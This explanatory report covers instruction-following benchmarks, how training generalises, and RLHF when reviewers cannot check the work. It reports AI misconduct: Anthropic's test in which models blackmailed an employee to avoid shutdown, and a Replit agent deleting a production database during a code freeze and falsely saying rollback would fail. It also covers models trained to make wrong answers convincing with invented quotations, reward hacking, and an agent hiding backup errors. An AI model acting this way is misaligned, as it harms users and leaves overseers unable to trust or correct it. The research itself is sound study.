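Xu and colleagues placed one to three of IFBench's constraints in conversations of four to ten user turns and scored only the last reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, satisfying every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks. Across all 14 models, the average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual constraints that models met hardly changed, so the drop came from having to meet several at once.

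Many failures were small. One user asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence became the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the checker rejected the whole poem. Most readers would forgive this, but a similar mismatch would break a program that needed an exact identifier. Longer reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6% but made its replies several times as long.

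*AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses expert-written rubrics instead. It has more than 1,600 human-written prompts, some with several turns. In one, the user asks for a karaoke playlist and rules out songs unsuitable for families, and the rubric checks whether the model still follows that rule in later turns. The best models scored about 75% when the benchmark was released. Surge AI, which helped to build AdvancedIF, now says that leading models have largely mastered the kind of constraint it tests. That may be premature, because Xu and colleagues wrote new tasks modelled on AdvancedIF's, and the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 76.5% of them. However, they tested no models from the second half of 2026.

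### ComplexConstraints and its scores

Mehta and colleagues designed ComplexConstraints to be harder. It has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. The prompts come from the work of people such as teachers, restaurant managers and film producers. In one prompt, which has 33 criteria, four crew members on a film shoot test positive for COVID. The model has to list their close contacts, write a calm memo that does not name the four, rearrange the shooting schedule without breaking union rules on rest, and write to the company insuring the film's completion.

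The table gives the scores from June 2026, followed by those on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboard, which includes models from November 2026. The Claude Sonnet 5.5 figure comes from an earlier version of the leaderboard, published before the newest Gemini models appeared. The last column is the criterion pass rate that each score would imply if failures were independent.

| Model | Tasks passed | Implied criterion pass rate |
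|---|---|---|
| *June 2026* | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 86.5% |
| *Later models* | | |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 73.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 98.1% |

The top score rose from 40% to 74% in about half a year, which means the miss rate per criterion fell from roughly one in 23 to one in 68. Because a task passes only if every criterion is met, small differences between models on each criterion become large differences in their scores. GPT-5.5 passed about eight times as many tasks as GPT-5.4, although the implied gap per criterion is only nine percentage points.

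These scores warrant caution. Surge AI sells training data, so it gains if developers believe their models need more of it. It also adjusted the difficulty of the prompts by trying them on a leading model, so the 40% figure does not estimate how often models fail ordinary professional requests. The later rise could partly reflect training on similar prompts, since Surge AI built 1,000 of them for that purpose. With only 75 tasks, gaps of a few points also mean little.

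The grader's errors matter more as scores rise. If the grader wrongly rejected 1.5% of the criteria that an answer had met, even a flawless model would pass about 73% of the tasks, which is roughly the rate the leading models reach now. On Xu and colleagues' rubric tasks, even the two model graders that agreed most often disagreed on about one criterion in 18. Changing the grader moved a model's task pass rate by as much as 8.7 points, although it barely changed the ranking. Mehta and colleagues' tests of their own grader should keep its errors well below that level. But when a model is graded as meeting 98.5% of the criteria, a person would have to reread the failed answers to tell the model's mistakes from the grader's.

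Scores remain much lower when the model has to discover what the client needs. Surge AI's tax benchmark has 50 assignments in which agents search client records and look for problems the client may have overlooked. An attempt succeeds if it earns 95% of the rubric, a more lenient rule than ComplexConstraints uses, yet the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded only 15.6% of the time. The assignments are also harder in other ways, such as the number of files, so the unstated requirements explain only part of the gap.

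### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People often reveal what they want over the course of a conversation. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce simulated this by splitting a complete request into pieces and giving them to the model over several turns, a method called sharding (Library Learning Space, 2025). Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models, compared with giving the models the whole request at the start.

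Xu and colleagues found no such effect. Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns, and models kept constraints from the first turn as often as more recent ones. The two results may be compatible, because the experiments differ in what comes before the final answer. In Laban and colleagues' set-up, the model starts work before it has all the information, and its early guesses stay in the conversation. Xu and colleagues instead gave every model the same earlier replies, written by a strong model, and asked only for the last one. Their tasks therefore test whether a model retains a requirement, but not whether it can abandon a wrong start. They also mention a separate study, SEQUOR, in which accuracy fell over 50 turns, especially when users kept adding constraints.

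According to The Decoder, Laban and colleagues suggest that when a conversation goes wrong, users ask for a summary of all the requirements and start a new conversation with it. This advice fits the explanation above, because the new conversation begins with the complete request and leaves out the failed attempts.

### Requests that cannot be met in full

Sometimes no answer satisfies every constraint. In one of Surge AI's prompts, a team of six has £3,000 to furnish an office, with a limit of £500 per person for everyone except the boss. One employee has a medical need. Suppose the only suitable chair costs £620. A reliable answer would include the chair if the total budget allows it, along with an explanation of the conflict and a request for the boss to approve the extra £120. An answer that substituted a £480 chair without mentioning the conflict would look tidier and pass any automated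 check of the spending limits, but it wouldn't meet the employee's medical need.

All-or-nothing scoring handles such cases badly unless the rubric covers them. A rubric that required both staying within the limit and including the chair would fail every answer, honest or not. It would need a criterion like "states that the chair exceeds the limit and asks for approval". Human raters could instead be too lenient, because a hurried reader may well prefer a complete plan to one that mentions a difficulty, and pass that preference on to a reward model.

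Tests provide little evidence about how models handle conflicting constraints, partly because test builders remove impossible requests. Xu and colleagues gave a strong model eight attempts at each task and dropped the task if all eight failed, since its constraints might conflict. This makes a low score easier to interpret, because the remaining tasks can be solved, but it also removes the cases in which a model should object. Another benchmark, IHEval, includes conflicts between a developer's standing instructions and a user's request, but a fixed order of priority settles them, so the model doesn't have to decide which requirement to sacrifice.

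Surge AI describes a restaurant scheduling request with too few available staff and legal limits on working hours for minors. A small model wrote "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift. After training on the company's prompts, it produced a full schedule and flagged only the shifts that nobody could fully staff. This is a single example chosen by a vendor, but it illustrates why a good test needs both possible and impossible requests. Together they catch models that give up too easily and models that always claim success.

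### Failures in use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that an AI coding assistant from the company Replit had deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the assistant was not to change anything without permission. The assistant told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

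This request had one simple constraint, but an agent has to respect it in every action it takes. If an agent obeyed it with 99.9% probability at each of 500 independent steps, it would still have about a 39% chance of breaking it at least once. Limiting what the agent can reach, as Replit promised to do, protects the data without requiring the agent to obey every time. The incident provides little evidence about whether human feedback was a cause, because the fault could lie in the model's training, Replit's instructions or the access the model had, and nobody repeated the session with a model trained differently.

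A Stanford University study of everyday use, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), analysed 249,834 Claude.ai website conversations that Anthropic sampled between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The researchers saw only summaries and statistics from Anthropic's analysis tool, not the conversations themselves. The tool detected friction in 49.7% of the conversations. In 38.6% of these it attributed the friction to the model alone, in 19.4% to the user alone, and in 42.0% to both, typically because a vague request led the model to misread what the user wanted. The model was therefore the only source of friction in about 19% of all conversations.

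Shao and colleagues count anything that slows a user down as friction, including a useful clarifying question, so friction is much broader than failure. Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the affected conversations. The measure also misses some failures, because the transcript contains no friction if a user accepts an answer without noticing that it breaks a requirement.

There is limited evidence that the labels are accurate. To develop each one, the researchers compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations from another dataset. Agreement began at 56%, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. This shows that the instructions fit those ten conversations, but not how accurate the labels are on a quarter of a million others.

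The study provides better evidence about what people ask for. Users tended to describe their goals in general terms, and 41% of conversations received the lowest score for breaking work into steps. Among conversations where the tool could assess a task's stakes, 56% involved work with serious or hard-to-reverse consequences. Unstated constraints are probably common in such high-stakes work, but benchmarks have only recently begun to include them. Like the Replit case, the study cannot isolate the effect of human feedback, because it does not compare models that differ only in their training.

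## Does training on demanding tasks carry over to cases it did not cover?

No training set contains every request people will make, so a model's reliability in unusual cases depends on how far the effects of training extend beyond its examples. Researchers call this generalisation. It takes several forms, which need separate evidence because a model can succeed at any one and fail at the others. Suppose developers train a model to write staff rotas for restaurants. It may then write a good rota for a hospital ward, which is a new task of the same type. It may or may not obey a type of constraint that no training rota contained, such as a cap on how many weekends anyone works in a quarter. Values may or may not carry over to new situations either. If training also rewarded the model for admitting when it could not fill a shift, it might or might not be as honest after making a mistake in the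 payroll.

### Training on expert rubrics

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 tasks built in the same way as the ComplexConstraints benchmark. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and the reward was the share of criteria each answer met. On the 100 or so tasks held back from training, the criterion pass rate rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times as large that did not have this training scored 73.9%.

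The gain is large, but a model that meets 73.4% of the criteria still fails nearly every task if passing requires meeting all of them. If failures were independent, the model would pass a task with 19 criteria, the median in the training set, about 0.3% of the time. Failures cluster, so the true figure is probably higher.

The more interesting results come from two outside benchmarks. These scores are task pass rates.

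| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **AdvancedIF, overall** | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| Many requirements in one request | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| Requirements from earlier in a conversation | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| A developer's standing instructions | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| **MultiChallenge, overall** | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| Keeping to an earlier instruction | 23.6% | 45.7% |
| Staying consistent with earlier replies | 33.5% | 44.0% |
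| Using details the user gave earlier | 59.5% | 65.3% |

Every training task was a single request, yet the largest gains came in long conversations and under standing instructions. Mehta and colleagues suspect that keeping track of 19 requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive together or over ten turns, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not train the same model on cheaper or simpler prompts, so the gains might have come from almost any extra practice at following instructions.

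The results also call for caution because they come from one training run, and a second run with a different random seed could give different numbers. Mehta and colleagues also work at Surge AI, which sells this kind of data. They describe AdvancedIF as independently designed, but Surge AI supplied its prompts and rubrics to Meta. MultiChallenge, which another group built, is therefore better evidence that the training carries over.

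Surge AI had already run a similar experiment with an agent. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online shop for computer parts, with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with more than 350 billion parameters, in one pass over 1,000 customer support tasks. A model again graded the answers against expert rubrics, and the reward was the share of criteria met. The pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

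After training, the model's average success rate also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks such as grading coursework and managing servers. Toolathlon checks results by running programs, so this improvement cannot come from fooling a model grader. Mehta and colleagues ran every task three times both before and after training, so ability can be separated from consistency.

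| Toolathlon tasks, out of 108 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three runs (pass^3) | 10 (9.3%) | 19 (17.6%) |
| Solved in one or two runs | 22 | 19 |
| Never solved | 76 | 70 |

Of the tasks the model could solve at all, it solved 31% every time before training and 50% afterwards. That difference matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended. Outcome consistency, the measure from the Princeton study, would have risen only from about 0.82 to 0.84, because it also counts a task that always fails as consistent. The trained model failed at least one of its three runs on each of the nine tasks in two categories, system monitoring and the note-taking program Notion. It also averaged 33.2 steps per task, up from 27.9, so some of the extra reliability may come from extra checking.

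Mehta and colleagues credit the realism and variety of their simulated shop and the quality of its rubrics. They tested one base model and built no cruder version of the shop for comparison, so these explanations remain guesses.

*AdvancedIF*, a paper from Meta, tests a cheaper source of rubrics. Its method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), uses several thousand expert-written rubrics to train a model to write more. RIFL also trains a second model on experts' verdicts to grade answers. This training raised the grader's agreement with people on held-back answers from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. Training Llama 4 Maverick with RIFL raised its AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points, from 51.4% to 58.1%. The gains on other benchmarks were smaller, at 2.9 points on MultiChallenge and 0.1 on IFEval, where the model already scored about 90%.

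Mehta and colleagues note that their small model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, more than Meta's RIFL model did, although they had not trained it on that benchmark's style of task. But it started with a much lower score and had more room to improve. Training eliminated about 12% of its failures on AdvancedIF, compared with 14% for Meta's model. On MultiChallenge, training eliminated 17% of its failures, compared with 5% for Meta's. The MultiChallenge result is consistent with Mehta and colleagues' view that training with human-written rubrics generalizes better than training with generated ones, but the base models and training methods also differed.

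The two groups disagree about how to reward partial success. In Meta's tests, rewarding an answer only when it met every criterion produced an AdvancedIF score of 58.1%, while rewarding the share of criteria met produced 53.6%. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, also uses the all-or-nothing rule. That rule would probably not have worked for Qwen3-4B at the start, since a model that misses 40% of criteria would almost never earn a reward on a list of 19. Meta's comparison also appears to contain an error, because the mixed reward's scores in AdvancedIF's three categories average 52.8%, but the published overall score is 55.7%.

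### New types of constraint

The evidence is less encouraging when the type of constraint changes. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test models on new types of constraint. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, satisfied the constraints in 82.4% of IFEval's prompts but only 28.9% of IFBench's. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

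The gap alone doesn't prove that models had learned only IFEval's rules, because some of IFBench's constraints are harder. One requires a text to have two statements for every question, which takes more planning than avoiding commas. The training experiments are more informative, though in most of them a program supplied the whole reward, with no human feedback.

One experiment kept the type of constraint the same and changed only the numbers. For the instruction to write at most a certain number of sentences, the training prompts used limits between 20 and 40, while the test used limits between 1 and 20. Models trained this way did consistently worse than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well as those trained on the test's range alone, and often better. A model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 can earn most of its reward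 by writing short answers of a fixed length, whatever limit the prompt sets. With a wider range, such answers exceed the limit often enough for the exact number to matter.

Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 29 new types of training constraint, none of them in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They used reinforcement learning to train an earlier version of Tülu 3 on this mixture, which raised its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, though it still failed more than half of the prompts. Its score on constraints about individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints helped, even though IFBench has at most two per prompt. The carry-over was partly by design, since the same team wrote both the new training constraints and IFBench's, and chose the training constraints to exercise skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying.

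Reasoning before answering also seems to help. When Pyatkin and colleagues started from models that had only been pretrained and had them reason at length, Llama 3.1, the model underlying Tülu 3, scored 54.1% on IFBench and Qwen2.5 scored 53.7%. Versions that had already been through ordinary instruction training scored 44.6% and 45.9%. The pretrained models were allowed many more tokens, so the result does not mean that earlier human-feedback training had damaged the instruction-trained versions.

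The choice between reinforcement learning and DPO mattered less on new constraints than on old ones. With the same prompts and starting model, reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval, which tests the old constraints, and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, which tests new ones, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%.

Single-turn training again carried over to conversation. A version of Qwen2.5 trained only on single requests satisfied 71.7% of IFBench's constraints when they were given in a later turn, compared with 68.6% for a version trained on conversations. This supports the pattern in Mehta and colleagues' results, although IFBench's conversations are short, with the user only asking the model to rewrite its last answer to meet a constraint.

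Training for constraints lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. The model had learned to prioritize constraints over the task in general. In an extreme case, a user asked how a flower shop should set its prices and added requirements about length, keywords and highlighting. The model repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and never addressed the prices.

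To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences. Answers that met a constraint earned extra reward if the reward model scored them well and lost some if it didn't. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%. At least in this single attempt, preference feedback kept the answers useful but undid most of the progress on new constraints. Researchers have since looked for better compromises. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports a method whose answers to IFBench prompts won 78% of direct comparisons with those from the original training, counting ties as half a win.

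### From easy tasks to hard ones

Raters can check work on easy tasks more reliably than work on hard ones. If training on easy tasks also made models do well on hard ones, raters' difficulty judging hard tasks would matter much less.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that easy examples gave Llama 2 most of the benefit of hard ones when it was tested on hard questions. With examples placed in the prompt, easy ones recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain from hard ones across six definitions of hardness. For instance, if a model scores 50% with no examples, 70% with hard ones and 66% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gain. The suggested explanation is that the model already had the relevant knowledge, and a few examples of any difficulty were enough to bring it out.

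Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They ranked the questions in six datasets using the answers of thousands of language models, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ answers question } q \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(\theta_m - b_q)$$

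where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_q$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the formula to all the answers yields both sets of numbers, with no human opinion about which questions are hard. By this measure, carry-over between difficulty levels was often limited. Neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements across the full range.

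The two findings may be compatible, because a question that is hard for people can be easy for a model. For a model that has memorised a textbook, a specialist question may be no harder than a simple one, so the step from "easy" to "hard" questions is small. Kordi and colleagues' ranking removes such cases. But they matter for human feedback, because they include work that the model can do and its raters cannot check, so the older result still gives some reason for hope there. Neither study shows what happens when a task is hard for both the model and the people judging it. Both also used questions with known answers, so they did not test the effect of noisy human judgments.

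In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarization and instruction following. RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike those in training, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar, but their outputs were less varied. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists this loss of variety as a known limitation of RLHF and notes that attempts to correct it do not always work. A model with less varied outputs, like the steady model in the earlier example, gains less from a second attempt.

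### Values in new situations

Developers also want a model to act on the same values in situations its training did not cover. In 2025 Anthropic tested this with fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an agent in a company's email system learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed the employee.

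Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct used ordinary RLHF data from chats, with no examples of tool use. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for conversation. Kutasov and colleagues rejected the possibility that training had accidentally encouraged the misconduct, because the models' behaviour improved during reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. In their view, a model with no relevant training falls back on patterns from its pretraining text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

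The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts chosen because the AI in them behaved well. This reduced its average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to only 15%. Selecting transcripts by the score of the reward model used in RLHF was even less effective, apparently because those scores were a poor measure of proper conduct in such situations. Training on transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

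But those figures overstate the improvement. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had not trained on these dilemmas. A company that relied on the original test would have missed that most of the misconduct remained.

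The training data that worked best consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Unlike in the tests, the model itself has no tools and no temptation to misbehave. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the results of training on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. Claude wrote the conversations and then revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how the model should behave and why. Without that revision, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

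Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories resembled the test. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training gave a small improvement too, even though the model never needed the tools.

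Little of this new data came from people rating answers. Humans wrote the constitution, and a model applied it to particular cases, much as a grader applies an expert's rubric. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests cover a finite set of invented situations and that most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence. The researchers trained models on documents explaining a set of intended values, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents came first. The examples alone evidently did not establish which principle they were meant to illustrate.

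Training against specific faults can also reduce them in cases the training did not cover. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once while preserving the model's other abilities, which may have ruled out fixes that suited only one test. The study tested only faults that researchers already knew how to measure.

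*Teaching Claude Why* reported successes, but seven months later, in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but Lindsey's team at Anthropic has unusual access to the failures because it investigates misconduct by the company's models, including recent security incidents.

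### What separates the successes from the failures?

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, and a narrow habit can score as well as a broad skill if both produce the same behaviour on the training examples. The experiment with sentence limits is the clearest example. Similarly, a model that had learned to resist temptation in only one kind of workplace scenario would do well on Anthropic's test dilemmas and badly in a wider audit.

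A model gains less from narrow habits when its training requirements are varied. The ComplexConstraints experiment used 900 tasks with around 20 criteria each. That makes roughly 18,000 requirements, most of them written for one task, so no short list of tricks would satisfy them. Pyatkin and colleagues used far more prompts, between 60,000 and 100,000 in most experiments, but built them from a few dozen types of constraint. This difference in variety could explain why training on the smaller dataset seems to have carried over further, though the models, rewards and tests were all different.

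Variety can't be the whole explanation, because revising the advice to fit Claude's constitution made a large difference even though the dilemmas stayed the same. Explanations may help by narrowing down which rule the examples illustrate. The same transcript could illustrate "do not blackmail the engineer" or "do not use private information to gain power over people", but only the broader rule applies to a customer's medical records. The work on easy examples suggests that it also helps if the model already has the skill. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in the same model, so their relative importance is unknown.

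The successful experiments also had a fairly trustworthy source of judgment. Experts wrote the rubrics and checked that the grader applied them properly, and the constitution gave Claude a detailed standard for revising its advice. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they used a reward model that judged the dilemmas badly. These findings do not rule out bad habits generalising too. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a model could learn that preference from the tasks they rated and apply it to tasks nobody has checked.

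## What happens when the people giving feedback cannot check the work?

If reviewers approve some wrong answers, a model can raise its score by being right more often or by making its wrong answers easier to accept.

### How wrong answers earn reward

Let $c$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that reviewers approve, and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

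$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose a model is right half the time, and reviewers approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They therefore approve 65% of its answers overall. If training makes the model right 75% of the time, approval rises to 77.5%. Approval also rises to 77.5% if the model is still right half the time but learns to argue so well that reviewers approve 65% of its wrong answers. A developer who tracked only approval could not tell these two outcomes apart.

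Better arguments for wrong answers also reduce the reward for being correct. Each extra percentage point of correctness adds $t-f$ points of approval, which is 0.5 points at the start but only 0.25 once reviewers accept 65% of wrong answers. Hard tasks make the problem worse, because raising $f$ increases approval more when the model is often wrong. These incentives apply whether or not the model intends to deceive.

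Hiring more reviewers helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose nine reviewers vote independently on a wrong answer. If each has a 40% chance of approving it, the majority approves it 27% of the time, but if each has a 65% chance, the majority approves it 83% of the time.

### An experiment with readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested whether this happens with real people. They used the reading and programming tasks described earlier, with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming.

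In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on 8,525 such arguments and a general one trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. For programming, they used the reward based on two simple tests.

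The evaluators were 35 readers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers could consult the full story. Within the three- and ten-minute limits, the evaluators judged answers that the model gave before and after RLHF to 250 questions per task. They did not know which version had written each answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

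| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates before and after are for the same questions. With the task-specific reward, the readers ended up wrong more than half the time.

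Carelessness does not explain the change. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of readers in the two reading settings and for 90% of programmers. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward, and these models became more accurate while false positives rose much less. The choice of reward therefore mattered, not just the use of reinforcement learning.

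The evaluators' comments show that both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but before RLHF that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. It also chose misleading passages from the story, no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

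The wrong programs became harder to catch in a different way. They often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier versions typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. The new programs also had more tangled logic and fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

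Other researchers had used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to automatically identify flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance.

### The missing stories

These results have often been cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the experiment's code and report two serious problems with the reading task in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During reinforcement learning, the code kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question.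 The second problem was that the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story.

The policy usually could not determine the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, so improving the argument was almost the only way to increase the reward. Chandna and colleagues first became suspicious when their own copies of the trained model each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

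They then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

To separate the effects of these changes, Chandna and colleagues removed the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full stories. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which is how they define reward hacking in this experiment. Missing stories alone therefore cannot explain the original decline. Llama 2, the old prompts or some other difference must also have contributed, and the researchers lacked the computing time to find out which. Their summary nevertheless attributes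 the reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

They also did not repeat the study's human evaluation, test its task-specific reward model or retrain its programming model. The human evaluation matters most because a policy can become more convincing even if its accuracy doesn't change, and detecting that would require people's verdicts.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose. They argued that real reviewers cannot check a long document in a few minutes, so a reward model that cannot see the story imitates them. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions either choice. They add that earlier experiments which hid the story from judges gave the judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

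The reply is a reasonable defence of the weak reward model, since reviewers often judge work without reading everything behind it, but a poor one of hiding most of the story from the policy. A company that wanted a model to answer questions about a document would let the model read it, and the new run suggests that RLHF then makes the model more accurate.

The human measurements are still valid because the evaluators had the full stories. With three minutes and the relevant text, they approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. The experiment also shows that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to answer correctly. It no longer supports the broader claim that a standard RLHF pipeline does this by default, at least on reading tasks.

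The criticisms weaken the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, though the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. But the reward did not come from human judgments, and only ten students evaluated the results.

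Chandna and colleagues accept that feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this incentive has already affected products whose developers trained on users' reactions. One of them, Micah Carroll, had studied this with a different team. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue that training on signals such as a thumbs-up rewards models for manipulating whichever users are vulnerable to it. In a separate study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often misled with technically true statements.

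### When reviewers see only part of the result

Reviewers can be careful, expert and unhurried and still lack information. In 2024 Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this case mathematically. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of an outcome $s$, and $O(s)$ the part of it that the reviewer sees. The reviewer forms beliefs about what really happened, where $B(s'\mid O(s))$ is the probability they give to outcome $s'$. The outcome then appears to be worth

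$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, so it trains the policy to produce the outcomes that look best. The average gap between appearance and reality splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big]=\bar E^{+}-\bar E^{-}$$

$\bar E^{+}$ is the average amount by which the reviewer overestimates outcomes, and $\bar E^{-}$ the average amount by which they underestimate them.

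Suppose an agent makes nightly backups that succeed 70% of the time, and the reviewer sees only a log. After a clean log, the reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the backup worked. After an error message, they know it failed. If a successful backup is worth 1 and a failed one 0, then:

| | Agent reports errors | Agent hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| True average value | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Apparent average value | 0.63 | 0.90 |
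| Overestimation, $\bar E^{+}$ | 0 | 0.27 |
| Underestimation, $\bar E^{-}$ | 0.07 | 0.07 |

RLHF would favour hiding the errors. The backups fail just as often either way, but now nobody knows when to repeat one.

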